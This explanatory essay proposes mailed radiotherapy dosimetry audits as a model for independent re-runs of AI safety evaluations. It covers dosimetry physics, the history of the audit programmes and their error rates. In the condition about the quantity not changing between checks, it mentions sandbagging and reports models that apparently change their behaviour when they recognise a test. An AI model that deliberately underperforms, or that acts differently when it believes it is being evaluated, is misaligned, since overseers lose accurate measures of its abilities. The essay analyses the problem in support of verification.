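# Mailed dosimetry audits in radiotherapy as a model for independent checks of AI safety evaluations

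## How hospitals and AI developers certify their own results

Radiotherapy treats disease, chiefly cancer, with ionizing radiation. A mailed dosimetry audit is an outside check on the machines that deliver the radiation. The auditor mails a few small radiation detectors (dosimeters) to a hospital. Staff there expose them to a dose calculated from their own calibration and mail them back. The auditor then measures the dose the detectors received and compares it with the dose the hospital calculated. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization have run such audits since the late 1960s, as has a centre in Houston.

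Companies that develop large AI models also certify their own work. They test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then publish results that outsiders can rarely check. An outside body might be able to repeat some of those tests and compare the numbers, as dosimetry auditors do, but that depends on exactly what hospitals and developers each certify.

### Dose, beams and calibration

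Dose in radiotherapy means absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of matter. Its unit is the gray, equal to one joule per kilogram. One gray warms water by only about a four-thousandth of a degree Celsius, but its biological effect is substantial. A common course of treatment gives a tumour about 60 gray in daily portions of about two gray.

The beam consists of X-rays from a linear accelerator or gamma rays from a radioactive cobalt-60 source. The operator of a cobalt unit sets a time, and the operator of an accelerator sets a number of monitor units, which are counts from a detector inside the machine. Neither setting is a dose in grays, so someone has to determine how much dose one minute or one monitor unit delivers under fixed conditions. That amount is the beam output, and physicists call determining it calibrating the beam.

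The job falls to the hospital's medical physicist, and the usual instrument is an ionization chamber, a small air-filled cavity in which radiation sets electric charge free. The physicist places the chamber in a tank of water. The tank is a phantom, an object that stands in for a patient. Depth, beam width and distance from the source all have prescribed values, known as reference conditions, so that two people who measure the same beam ought to get the same number. The dose at the chamber is then a short product:

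D = M × N × k

Here M is the chamber's reading, corrected for factors such as air temperature and pressure. N is the number of grays per unit of charge for that chamber in cobalt-60 radiation, and k corrects for the difference between cobalt-60 and the beam being measured. Dividing D by the monitor units used gives the beam output. The physicist measures M, but N comes from a standards laboratory, which has compared its instruments with a recognised primary standard. An unbroken chain of such comparisons is called traceability.

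Every treatment then uses the result. The planner calculates the machine setting for a patient by dividing the prescribed dose by the beam output, with corrections for the size, depth and shape of the field. If the physicist's figure for the output is 5% too low, every patient treated with that beam gets about 5% too much radiation.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations for language models, shows how an ordinary mistake could change the dose patients receive. On some items, a model ignored the stated distance at which the calibration applied. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so a few centimetres matter. A clinic that used the model's answers unchecked would have delivered 3 to 6.5% more than the prescribed dose on every field centred on the machine's point of rotation. Accuracy matters because too much dose damages healthy tissue and too little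 may fail to control the tumour. According to the physicist D. I. Thwaites in the IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter* (2019), experts generally recommend that the dose be within 5–6% of the prescription, at 95% confidence, for the whole chain from calibration to patient, so this one mistake could use up the entire allowance.

A hospital would not easily notice that its output figure was wrong. Professional guidance recommends a second calculation for each treatment, with its own algorithm and data. This catches arithmetic errors, but not a wrong output figure that both calculations start from. Measuring again with the same chamber and the same mistaken value of N only reproduces the error. Physicists also have to rely on what manufacturers give them. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine, AAPM (2025), issued guidance on how to validate "closed" or "black box" systems independently, because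 vendors now sell treatment machines together with a package of data, tools and test procedures.

In the 1960s many hospitals could not measure dose reliably. *Checking Dosimetry Accuracy by Post*, by Eisenlohr and Abedin-Zadeh, describes a 1966 IAEA inquiry that used questionnaires and inspections. Roughly three in ten of the hospitals it reached either had no dosimeter or relied on one that nobody had recalibrated since buying it. By early 1973, more than 300 centres had returned a later questionnaire on routine practice. In industrially advanced countries, 55% of centres made regular dose measurements and 9% made none, compared with 43% and 16% in developing countries.

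The 1966 figures cover only the hospitals that the IAEA's questionnaires and advisers reached, which were not a random sample of the world's hospitals. They show that a good many of these hospitals had no working dosimeter and so no means of knowing whether they were giving the right dose, though some may have been giving it anyway.

In a mailed audit, "dose" can refer to four quantities. The prescribed dose is what the doctor orders for the patient, and the delivered dose is what the patient's tissue receives. The stated dose is what a centre says it gave to an audit dosimeter, calculated from its own calibration, and the measured dose is what the auditor reads from that dosimeter. The audit compares the stated dose with the measured dose in a test set-up with no patient present, so it does not measure the dose that any patient received.

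### How a developer tests its own model

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, behaves harmfully or resists misuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses some property of a system, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. By this definition, a mailed audit is verification, because the auditor checks a hospital's claim about its beam. The AI counterpart would be a re-run, in which an outside party repeats a developer's evaluation to get a comparable result.

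Developers report their evaluations in system cards, which describe a model's properties and risks and usually appear with its release. Anthropic's roughly 200-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical example of self-certification. Anthropic acknowledges in it that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

The biology tests in that card illustrate the procedure. Anthropic first had to choose what to test, because a model passes through many snapshots in training and each snapshot can exist in several versions. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, and a "helpful-only" version has none. Anthropic then gave the model tasks, graded the answers and compared the scores with its own thresholds. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80. On virology questions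 with images, it scored 0.58, and the threshold was the average score of human experts, 0.221. Anthropic weighed these results together with ratings from specialists who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 may be able to give significant help with known biological or chemical weapons, and it applies safeguards on the assumption that the model can.

Some of the most important judgements in the card do not rest on scores. When Anthropic assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could take over AI research from people, it gave the most weight to the impression of staff who had used the model every day, to whom it did not seem close to replacing them. That may well be the best evidence available, but outsiders cannot check it by re-running a test.

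A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not bring it out. Safety training can also lower scores, since a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores badly on virology. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records that some developers argue they know best how to elicit their own models' abilities. It also records the worry that a developer has a conflict of interest when the test may show its product to be dangerous.

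Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. Earlier Claude models struggled to play *Pokémon FireRed* even with scaffolds that supplied extra tools. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model had beaten the game with a minimal scaffold that let it see the screen. A score therefore applies to the combination of model, scaffold and level of effort that was tested.

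In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that the leading AI companies largely determine what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret it. Outsiders do get some access. For example, the evaluator METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary.

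### The argument from analogy

Writers on AI oversight have looked for models in many other industries. Brundage and colleagues discuss food testing, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing (in which a company hires experts to attack its computer systems) and financial auditing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on consumer products and energy to support a policy of "trust but verify". The closest equivalent to a mailed audit is probably the proficiency test that forensic laboratories take. Kalkar and colleagues mention this test, but they propose it for the people who evaluate AI, not for the developers.

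Nobody appears to have used mailed dosimetry audits to argue for independent checks of AI safety evaluations, so the argument here is an analysis rather than an account of anyone's stated position. Hospitals certified their own beams, and outside checks found errors and got them corrected. AI developers also certify their own models, so the argument would be roughly that outside re-runs would find errors in AI safety evaluations and get them corrected too. In this analogy, the developer's reported score corresponds to the stated dose, and the score from the re-run corresponds to the measured dose.

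The conclusion follows only if seven conditions that hold at least roughly in radiotherapy also hold in AI. Six are about the measurement and one is about the people involved.

1. Those who certify themselves make errors that they do not see. The IAEA's auditors think that hospitals might never have discovered some of their discrepancies without independent audits. In AI, Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. This is encouraging, but it is a slightly different thing. Those testers found faults in a model. A dosimetry audit finds a fault in the number that a hospital has put on its beam.

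2. An outsider can measure the same quantity by a separate and trustworthy route. A dosimetry auditor has a different instrument from the hospital's, and the readings trace back to primary standards. AI has no primary standard for how dangerous a model is, and in 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Some tests also exist in only one place. CoBench, one of Anthropic's, asks a model to diagnose past engineering problems from Anthropic's own code, logs and internal messages.

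3. The conditions can be fixed so that the two numbers are comparable. Reference conditions do this for a beam. For a model they would have to cover the snapshot, the version, the prompts, the scaffold and the computing time, and small changes can matter. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology questions with images, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, so the two models changed places. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful, and it may be right. But here one company was repeating its own test.

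4. Real disagreement can be told from noise, and it leads to correction. An auditor needs a tolerance, the largest disagreement between stated and measured values that passes without follow-up. Suppose that a re-run of the virology task on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 came out at 0.79. The model would now fall below Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. Has the re-run exposed an error? Without some idea of how far scores scatter from one run to the next, nobody can tell, and nobody knows what the developer ought to correct.

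5. The quantity does not change between checks, or because of the check. A beam is the same whether or not a dosimeter lies in it. Models change quickly: Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and the next version came out ten weeks later, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records. Models may also behave differently under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it then acts differently, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high for awareness of being tested, on a scale where a high score means that the awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.1 stood at 35%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic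 offers little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

6. A pass says something about the conditions that matter. Beam output is a factor in every patient's dose, so a pass in a water tank has a definite bearing on treatment even with no patient there. The step from a test score to harm in the world is much less clear. Anthropic plans to drop one of its biology tests, on designing DNA that slips past the screening of companies that synthesise it, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically. Other tests examine something that ordinary users never meet. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent left out safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

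7. Those who undergo the check take part in good faith. A mailed audit can catch a mistake, but it offers little protection against a hospital set on rigging the result. Other industries give some reason to worry. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, the American regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% reported undue pressure from management. They also judge that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The hospitals in the early mailed audits had little to gain by cheating. According to Eisenlohr and Abedin-Zadeh, they received their results in strict confidence, and those with large deviations got detailed instructions for putting things right. For an AI developer, the results of an evaluation can affect whether it releases a model, and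 with what safeguards.

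## How a mailed dosimeter checks a beam

A mailed audit gives the auditor a separate measurement of a hospital's beam without anyone travelling. It works because when radiation deposits energy in certain crystals and glasses, they store part of it for weeks, which is long enough to mail them.

### From application to certificate

Under the IAEA's 2010 rules, an audit starts with an application form, which the hospital's chief physicist and head radiation oncologist sign. The service is free. The laboratory organises ten rounds a year, and a hospital can have up to three beams checked in its round. A hospital that has just installed a machine, replaced a cobalt source or seen unusual skin reactions in its patients can apply at any time and goes to the front of the queue.

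The package contains small capsules of lithium fluoride powder (glass rods since 2017), instructions, a data sheet and, on request, a stand. The hospital's physicist mounts a capsule in the stand in a tank of water, under reference conditions. The physicist then uses the hospital's beam output to calculate the machine setting that should give the capsule 2 Gy, and turns the beam on. The physicist records the set-up, the calculation and the stated dose on the data sheet.

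Meanwhile, the IAEA irradiates its own capsules to 2 Gy with a cobalt-60 source for every hospital beam in the round. A capsule's signal fades slightly with time, so it helps if staff read the laboratory's and the hospital's capsules at about the same time after irradiation, and late irradiations are unwelcome. If the hospital's capsules reach the laboratory within six weeks of irradiation, the result follows one to four weeks later. Otherwise they wait for a free slot on the reader. Liou's *Dosimetry audits for safe and effective radiotherapy treatment* says the whole process, from application to result, takes four to six months for regular participants and much less for urgent requests.

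The dosimeters do not always come back. The return rate was about 60% in the 1990s and passed 90% in 2000, after the IAEA started giving hospitals more direct help with their results. The IAEA also warns hospitals that it may report them to the health ministry if they keep the dosimeters.

IAEA staff redo the hospital's arithmetic from the data sheet, which can expose calculation errors unrelated to the beam. They also divide the measured dose by the stated dose, and a ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 is acceptable. The hospital gets a separate certificate for each beam.

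The centre in Houston, now called IROC Houston (for Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core), uses an even simpler set-up, described in *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* (Ibbott, Haworth and Followill, 2013). Every year each hospital gets a lightweight platform and some small acrylic blocks with dosimeters inside. The physicist puts a block on the platform, in the beam, without a water tank. A small block scatters less radiation onto the dosimeter than a tank or a patient would, so Houston corrects for the difference. Houston also asks each hospital how it calibrates the beam, because the correction depends on the conditions for which the hospital states the dose.

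In both programmes the hospital runs the machine and the auditor reads the result. When an outside evaluator re-runs an AI evaluation, it normally does both jobs and therefore needs access to the model. To follow the mailed audit more closely, the evaluator could send the developer a set of tasks, let the developer run them on its own systems, and grade the raw transcripts. This would be inexpensive and could catch errors in grading. But a developer that elicited its model's abilities poorly the first time would probably do so again, and the two scores would agree even though both were too low.

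### What the dosimeter stores

Lithium fluoride is an electrical insulator, so its electrons normally stay in low-energy states and cannot move through the crystal. Radiation lifts some of them into a higher energy band, where they can move. Most drop back at once, but some get trapped at intermediate energy levels created by impurities that manufacturers add to the crystal. These electrons stay trapped at room temperature, and their number is roughly proportional to the absorbed dose.

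To read the dose, a technician heats the powder. The heat frees the electrons, which release their stored energy as light when they drop back to a lower energy state, and a sensitive detector measures the light. Light released this way is called thermoluminescence, and the device is a thermoluminescent dosimeter, or TLD.

Heating empties the traps, so a technician gets only one reading from each sample of powder. IROC Houston treats the powder as disposable and commissions a new batch every year, enough for nearly 100,000 capsules. Reading is also slow, taking about 45 seconds per sample and about six minutes per measurement point, according to the centre. It used to wait 10 to 14 days after irradiation for the fading to settle.

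An optically stimulated luminescence dosimeter (OSLD) stores energy in much the same way, but the technician releases it with light instead of heat. Houston's dosimeter is a thin layer of aluminium oxide in a light-tight plastic case about a centimetre square. Green light frees some of the electrons, which makes the crystal emit blue light, and filters ensure that the detector registers only the blue.

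Each reading at Houston uses up only about 0.2% of the signal. The loss depends on the equipment. *Optically Stimulated Luminescence Dosimetry* (Bokulić, Budanec and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of about 0.04% per reading for the same type of dosimeter on two readers, in tests for a planned Croatian audit. Because the loss is so small, technicians can average several readings and, if a result looks odd, read the same dosimeter again weeks later. A measurement point takes about 30 seconds. The main precaution is to keep the case shut, since daylight would also release the stored energy.

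The IAEA now uses glass dosimeters that work by radiophotoluminescence. Radiation creates stable centres in the silver-containing glass, and these centres glow orange under ultraviolet light. Glowing does not use them up, so a technician can read the glass repeatedly with practically no loss of signal. Heating the glass to a high temperature clears it for another audit.

### From light to dose

The reader gives an amount of light, which the auditor has to convert into grays. IROC Houston's *TLD Remote Monitoring Program* sets out the calculation:

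D = S × (V/mg) × KF × KL × KE × KISQ × PSF ÷ DDF × KDECAY

The formula has the same form as the one for an ionization chamber: a reading, a calibration factor and a string of corrections.

The reading, V/mg, is the light per milligram of powder. The sensitivity, S, is the number of grays per unit of this reading. Staff determine S in each session by reading capsules that have received a known dose. At Houston, this dose is 3 Gy from a cobalt-60 source for TLDs and 1 Gy for OSLDs (Alvarez, Kry and colleagues, 2017, *TLD and OSLD dosimetry systems for remote audits*).

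The next three factors correct for differences between the hospital's capsule and the reference capsules. KF accounts for fading. KL is needed because lithium fluoride gives slightly more light per gray at higher doses, so a capsule that received 2 Gy needs a small upward correction when the reference capsules received 3 Gy. KE is needed because the powder responds slightly differently to an accelerator beam than to cobalt-60.

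Most of the remaining factors are geometric and convert the dose in a small acrylic block into the dose at the point for which the hospital states its output. KISQ, the inverse square correction, corrects for any difference in distance from the source. PSF, the peak scatter factor, adds the scattered radiation that a full-sized phantom would have contributed. DDF, the depth dose factor, adjusts for depth. KDECAY applies only to cobalt machines, whose source weakens by about 1% a month.

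Suppose a hospital's calibration gives 1.00 Gy per 100 monitor units. The physicist sets 200 monitor units and states a dose of 2.00 Gy. In Houston, 20.0 mg of powder from the capsule gives 3,406 units of light, or 170.3 per milligram. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the ranges in the third column of the table, which are those IROC Houston gives for its corrections.

| Factor | What it covers | Range of the correction | Invented value |
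|---|---|---|---|
| S | Grays per unit of signal per milligram | – | 0.0100 |
| V/mg | Light per milligram of powder | – | 170.3 |
| KF | Fading before the reading | 5–160 days | 1.010 |
| KL | Light not quite proportional to dose | 0.5–6 Gy | 1.005 |
| KE | Beam energy | X-rays up to 25 MV, electrons of 5–25 MeV | 1.020 |
| KISQ | Distance from the source | – | 1.020 |
| PSF | Scatter missing from the small block | – | 1.035 |
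| DDF (divides) | Depth of the capsule | – | 0.990 |
| KDECAY | Decay of a cobalt source | – | 1.000 |

The first five factors multiply to 1.763 Gy, the dose to the powder inside its block. The geometrical factors raise this to the measured dose:

1.763 × 1.020 × 1.035 ÷ 0.990 × 1.000 = 1.88 Gy

The measured dose is 0.94 of the stated dose, so the beam seems to deliver 0.94 Gy per 100 monitor units, while the hospital believes it delivers 1.00 Gy. If the calibration is wrong, a patient prescribed 60 Gy is getting about 56.4 Gy.

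But the calibration may not be at fault. A physicist who placed the block about 3 cm too far from the source would get nearly the same ratio from a correctly calibrated machine, and patients would still receive the right dose. Auditors can't tell these two cases apart from the ratio alone, so they have to read the hospital's description of what it did and often ask it to repeat the irradiation.

Without any corrections, the same capsule would have given 1.70 Gy, and the hospital would have looked 15% low. The corrections in this example together exceed the error the audit is meant to detect. The comparison is fair only because the auditor measured the corrections beforehand, over a known range of conditions. But AI evaluation seems to have no accepted factor for converting a score obtained with one scaffold, or one amount of computing time, into the score another would have given.

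For the newer dosimeters, IROC Houston's *OSLD Remote Dosimetry Program* gives almost the same formula. There is no powder to weigh, so the reading R replaces V/mg, and a new factor corrects for the sensitivity of the individual dosimeter. This correction matters because sensitivity can vary by more than the uncertainty of a whole audit measurement. Bokulić and colleagues tested 3,679 small chips of beryllium oxide, another optically stimulated material, and found a standard deviation in sensitivity of about 2.2% among the 3,502 that remained after they removed outliers.

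### How precise the measurement is

If an auditor checked the same unchanged beam many times, the measured dose would vary slightly. Auditors report this scatter as a standard deviation. For Houston's optically stimulated system, Ibbott and colleagues put it at 1.5% and Alvarez and colleagues at 1.6%, with 1.3% for the centre's TLDs. Kry, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Remote beam output audits*, list 1.7% for Houston. These estimates differ too little to change how anyone would read a result.

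With a standard deviation of 1.5%, about two thirds of measurements fall within 1.5% of the true dose and about 99% fall within 4%, which is why auditors can use a limit of 5%. In the invented example, if the machine delivered 2.00 Gy, measured doses would scatter around 2.00 Gy with a standard deviation of 0.03 Gy. A result of 1.88 Gy is four standard deviations away. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand audits.

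Kry and colleagues did a similar calculation for 210,167 results from four audit programmes and expected measurement noise alone to push about 50 of them past the limit. A hospital with a good beam therefore has a very small risk of a false alarm.

Part of this precision comes from averaging the readings of the three TLD capsules or two optically stimulated dosimeters in each of Houston's blocks, which reduces random scatter. Averaging does not reduce an error in S. If the reference capsules received a dose 1% higher than the staff thought, every result from that session would be wrong by 1% in the same direction, however many capsules they read.

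### How the two programmes began

The IAEA set up its dosimetry laboratory in 1961. Its first tasks were to build a calorimeter, which measures dose directly from the tiny rise in temperature that radiation causes, and to find a way of comparing doses by mail. Staff took the calorimeter around Europe to check beams, but they could not mail it to hospitals.

The first postal trial, in 1965, used Fricke dosimeters, which contain an iron solution that radiation changes chemically. Andrée Dutreix, a physicist at the Institut Gustave Roussy near Paris who organised her own comparison with them, recalled their drawbacks in the IAEA's newsletter. Each dosimeter had a volume of about two cubic centimetres and needed 50 to 100 Gy for an accurate reading, at least 25 times the dose that a TLD capsule gets. Shipping them and getting them through customs was also a nuisance.

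In 1966 the IAEA tried TLDs with a few advanced clinics. The dosimeters were cheap, easy to mail and precise enough. Three larger pilots followed, with about 50 centres in 13 countries. The World Health Organization joined in 1968. It contributed money and helped distribute the dosimeters, and its regional office for the Americas promoted the service in Latin America. The first batch in the IAEA's database dates from 1969.

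In the 1970s or early 1980s, Hans Svensson, who later became a section head at the IAEA, visited as an expert a country with a single cobalt machine. The mechanism that should have moved the source into position did not work properly, so patients received no radiation while staff believed they were treating them. This was not a calibration error, but a mailed dosimeter would have revealed it by recording no dose.

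For more than twenty years the service checked only cobalt machines. It added accelerators in 1991, when they were already common in richer countries. After 1998, automatic readers raised the number of beams checked each year from 100–150 to 300–400. In 2017 the laboratory retired its ageing TLD readers and switched to glass dosimeters. The IAEA still listed these for its audits in 2025, alongside optically stimulated dosimeters.

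The Houston programme, by contrast, was created to support clinical trials. The US National Cancer Institute was paying for trials in which many hospitals treated patients to the same plan, and the results would mean little if "60 Gy" was a different dose in each hospital. In 1968 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston won a competition to run the Radiological Physics Center, an independent office that would check the participating hospitals. The office became IROC Houston in 2014.

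Houston almost certainly began its mailed TLD checks of X-ray beams in 1977. Its directors and Svensson both give that year, and *Commissioning of an Optically-Stimulated Luminescence (OSL) system for remote dosimetry audits* (Aguirre, Alvarez and colleagues, 2009) states that the centre had used TLDs for remote audits for 30 years. IROC Houston, however, writes that its TLD system had been in use since 1968, the year the centre opened and its physicists began visiting hospitals in person. They may have used TLDs in some other way during those early years, or 1968 may simply be the centre's opening date. Houston added electron beams to the mailed programme in 1982 and proton beams in 2007, and it moved most of its audits to optically stimulated dosimeters in 2010.

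### How many beams they check

Kry and colleagues compared six programmes in 2018. Their figures for beams per year are averages.

| Programme | Dosimeter | How often | Mandatory? | Beams per year | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IROC Houston | OSLD | Every year | Yes | 16,680 | 1.7% |
| Radiation Dosimetry Services, Houston | TLD | On request | No | 11,775 | 1.3% |
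| IAEA/WHO | TLD (glass since 2017) | On request | No | 623 | 1.5% cobalt, 1.7% X-rays |
| Japan Clinical Oncology Group | Glass | Every three years | Yes | About 500 | 1.1% |
| Australian Clinical Dosimetry Service | OSLD | Every other year | Yes | 392 | 1.3% X-rays, 1.7% electrons |
| European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer | Various | On joining a trial, if the last audit is over two years old | Yes | 356 | Varies |

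An audit can be called "mandatory" even when no law requires it. IROC Houston mainly serves hospitals in North American clinical trials, and hospitals must take part in its audits to enter patients in those trials. The IAEA has no similar way to compel the hospitals it serves, which are in low- and middle-income countries and request the audit themselves.

The two Houston programmes check about fifteen times as many beams as the other four put together, partly because one machine can produce several beams (X-rays and electrons of different energies) and Houston counts each of them. In 2018 IROC Houston measured nearly 18,250 beams from over 4,400 machines at 2,214 institutions, according to the IAEA's newsletter. Alvarez and colleagues put the figure at more than 20,000 a year.

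The IAEA's own totals are harder to reconcile. Izewska, Bokulic and colleagues (2020), in *50 Years of the IAEA/WHO postal dose audit programme for radiotherapy*, analysed 13,756 results from the programme's first half-century. About five years later, IAEA's *Spotlight on a Seibersdorf Sexagenarian* gives a total of more than 22,700 beams, in nearly 2,900 hospitals and 145 countries. To reach that total, the laboratory would have had to check well over 1,500 beams a year, but the same page reports just over 2,200 for the latest two years together, and Liou reports 800 to 900 a year. The IAEA has probably changed what it counts. The recent rate of about 1,100 beams a year looks like the safer figure, and is still nearly double the average in the table.

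The IAEA audits around 300 hospitals a year, a small share of the more than 7,600 radiotherapy centres on its register. Many of the others can use another audit programme. In 2017, 45 organisations in 39 countries confirmed that they ran dosimetry audits, several with methods the IAEA had helped to develop. The IAEA still judged that all these programmes together could not adequately serve the world's centres.

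## What the mailed audits found

In the early years of the IAEA's service, about half of the beams it checked delivered doses that differed from the stated dose by more than 5%. As far as anyone knows, the physicists at those hospitals believed their figures were correct. The results therefore bear on the first condition of the argument from analogy, that people who certify their own work make errors they do not see.

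### Fifty years of IAEA results

By the early 1990s, 65–70% of results fell within 5%, and by 2019 the IAEA reported 96–97%. When a result falls outside the limit, staff contact the hospital's physicist, look for the cause and ask for a repeat irradiation. After this follow-up, about 99% of results are acceptable. Izewska and colleagues describe a rise from about 50% to 99%, but the 99% includes follow-up, which the IAEA only began doing regularly in 1996. A fairer comparison uses only first checks, where the share of acceptable results rose from about 50% to 96–97%.

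Old cobalt machines did worst. Between 2008 and 2018, 12% of 1,510 cobalt beams were outside the limit, compared with 4% of 5,190 X-ray beams from accelerators. About 3% of the cobalt beams and 1% of the X-ray beams were off by more than 20%. Only about 70% of results from cobalt machines over 30 years old were acceptable, compared with more than 90% for those under ten. The IAEA partly blames wear and poor maintenance. Age may not be the only problem, since hospitals with a single machine also did worse than those with several, perhaps because they have fewer physicists.

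Not all of these failures were calibration errors. The most common causes the IAEA found were placing the dosimeter incorrectly, miscalculating the dose, and making a combination of mistakes. After the IAEA produced teaching material on set-up and calculation, trivial mistakes fell by about half. In several other cases, the IAEA confirmed that the discrepancy mattered for treatment.

### More than 200,000 results since 2010

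Kry and colleagues pooled results from four programmes: 114,124 from IROC Houston, 90,024 from Radiation Dosimetry Services, 4,240 from the IAEA and 1,779 from the Australian service. They applied the same 5% limit to all the results. They left out results where the hospital had admitted a mistake with the dosimeters before seeing its score. They also left out doses close to zero or double the expected amount, which suggest that someone forgot to irradiate the dosimeters or did it twice.

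Of the 210,167 results, 1,323 (0.63%) were out of tolerance. The rate was 1.6% for the IAEA and zero for Australia. The two Houston programmes supplied 97% of the data, so the overall rate mostly reflects North American hospitals.

Electron beams failed more often than X-ray beams, especially at the lowest and highest energies. The dose from an electron beam changes more steeply with depth, and calibrating the beam takes more steps.

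Because a hospital has many beams, the share of hospitals with a beam out of tolerance is higher than the 0.63% rate for individual beams. Each year, IROC Houston checks every X-ray beam and three electron beams on each machine. In an average year, 4.5% of its institutions had at least one beam out of tolerance, and over about eight years 19% did.

The same arithmetic would apply to AI. If 1% of the scores in system cards were wrong (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, a card with 50 scores would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong score. But an outsider who re-ran only two of the 50 would have a 2% chance of picking a wrong one.

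If errors cluster in a few weak institutions, auditors could concentrate on those. If every institution had an independent 4.5% chance of failing each year, about 31% would fail at least once in eight years. The actual figure was 19%, which suggests that some institutions failed repeatedly, though it may also be low because some did not take part for the whole period. Houston's older data suggest the opposite. Ibbott and colleagues report that 41% of institutions had exactly one discrepancy between 1998 and 2008, and that far fewer had two or more. They conclude that significant errors can apparently occur at any institution at any time.

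### What had gone wrong

Kry and colleagues also describe calibration errors at 29 institutions, which the auditors had confirmed, for example by going through the hospitals' worksheets. The errors affected 93 beams, and seven of the errors were larger than 8%.

The causes were mostly mundane. Some worksheets had factors that were multiplied incorrectly or copied from a different beam energy. Some physicists used broken or unsuitable equipment, entered a wrong number or set up the measurement incorrectly. Others measured an electron beam at one depth and stated its output at another, but skipped the conversion or used the wrong ratio.

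Several errors came from the barometer, which physicists use to correct the chamber's reading. A 3% error in the pressure reading causes an error of about 3% in the calibration of every beam the physicist measures with it. Of the 29 errors, 13 affected every beam on a machine, 13 affected only one or two beams, and the other three affected either the X-ray beams or the electron beams.

Similar mistakes could occur in AI evaluations, where developers also use software and settings to turn raw records into a reported number. A wrong formula in a grading script, or a setting left over from the previous model, would be just as easy to overlook. AI developers very likely make such mistakes sometimes, but the radiotherapy results can't be used to estimate how often.

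In 12 of the 29 cases (41%), the auditor did not catch the error at the beam's first audit. In eight of the 12, the error arose after that audit. In the other four, the results were within tolerance but consistently high or low, and the auditors eventually noticed the pattern. Auditors found eight of the 29 errors without any result going beyond 5%, because they followed up a trend or a result near that limit.

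A single check on a new machine would have missed all 12. If an outside body re-ran a developer's evaluation once and then trusted the method for later models, it could miss problems in the same way, because developers keep changing their evaluation software.

Even if all 93 beams affected in the 29 cases had failed one audit each, those cases would explain only about 7% of the 1,323 results. Measurement noise would explain about another 4%. The rest are some mixture of wrong calibrations and mishandled dosimeters. Nobody knows the proportions, because hospitals usually don't tell the auditor what they found.

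During in-person visits, IROC Houston's staff measure the beams themselves with an ionization chamber, so a hospital's mistake with a mailed dosimeter cannot explain any error they find. Kry and colleagues cite visits covering 1,020 accelerators since 2000, in which 20% of institutions had an error of at least 4% in an electron beam and 8% had one in an X-ray beam. They infer that many of the unexplained failures in the mailed audits could well be real calibration errors. That seems reasonable, but the visits used a limit of 4% instead of 5%. Houston also schedules a visit when it can't resolve a discrepancy remotely, so the hospitals it visits may be worse than average.

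### Why the published failure rates differ

Published failure rates run from 0.4% to 12%. The lowest comes from *Beam Output Audit results within the EORTC Radiation Oncology Group network* (Hurkmans, Christiaens and colleagues, 2016), which analysed reports from centres taking part in trials run by the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC).

| Figures from | Results covered | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
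|---|---|---|---|
| Ibbott and colleagues | US beams checked with TLDs | More than 5% in dose, or 5 mm in electron depth, at first measurement | 5–6% |
| IAEA | IAEA audits, 2008–2018 | More than 5% in dose | 12% cobalt, 4% X-rays |
| Kry and colleagues | IAEA audits with TLDs, from 2010 | More than 5% after rounding, with known audit mistakes removed | 1.6% |
| Kry and colleagues | All four programmes, from 2010 | As above | 0.63% |
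| Hurkmans and colleagues | Centres in EORTC trials, 2005–2013 | More than 5% in dose | 0.4% |

Houston's older figure of 5–6% included a second test, which checked how deep an electron beam penetrates. A beam can have the right output and still fail this test. The older data also come from the TLD years, whereas Kry and colleagues used only Houston's results from optically stimulated dosimeters, which start in mid-2010, and failure rates kept falling after that. It is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

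The two sets of IAEA figures are harder to reconcile because they cover many of the same audits. In the IAEA's own table, cobalt and X-ray beams combined failed about 5.8% of the time, more than three times the rate Kry and colleagues give. Removing zero and double doses can't explain the difference, because the rate is still about 4.4% after dropping every result that was off by more than 20%.

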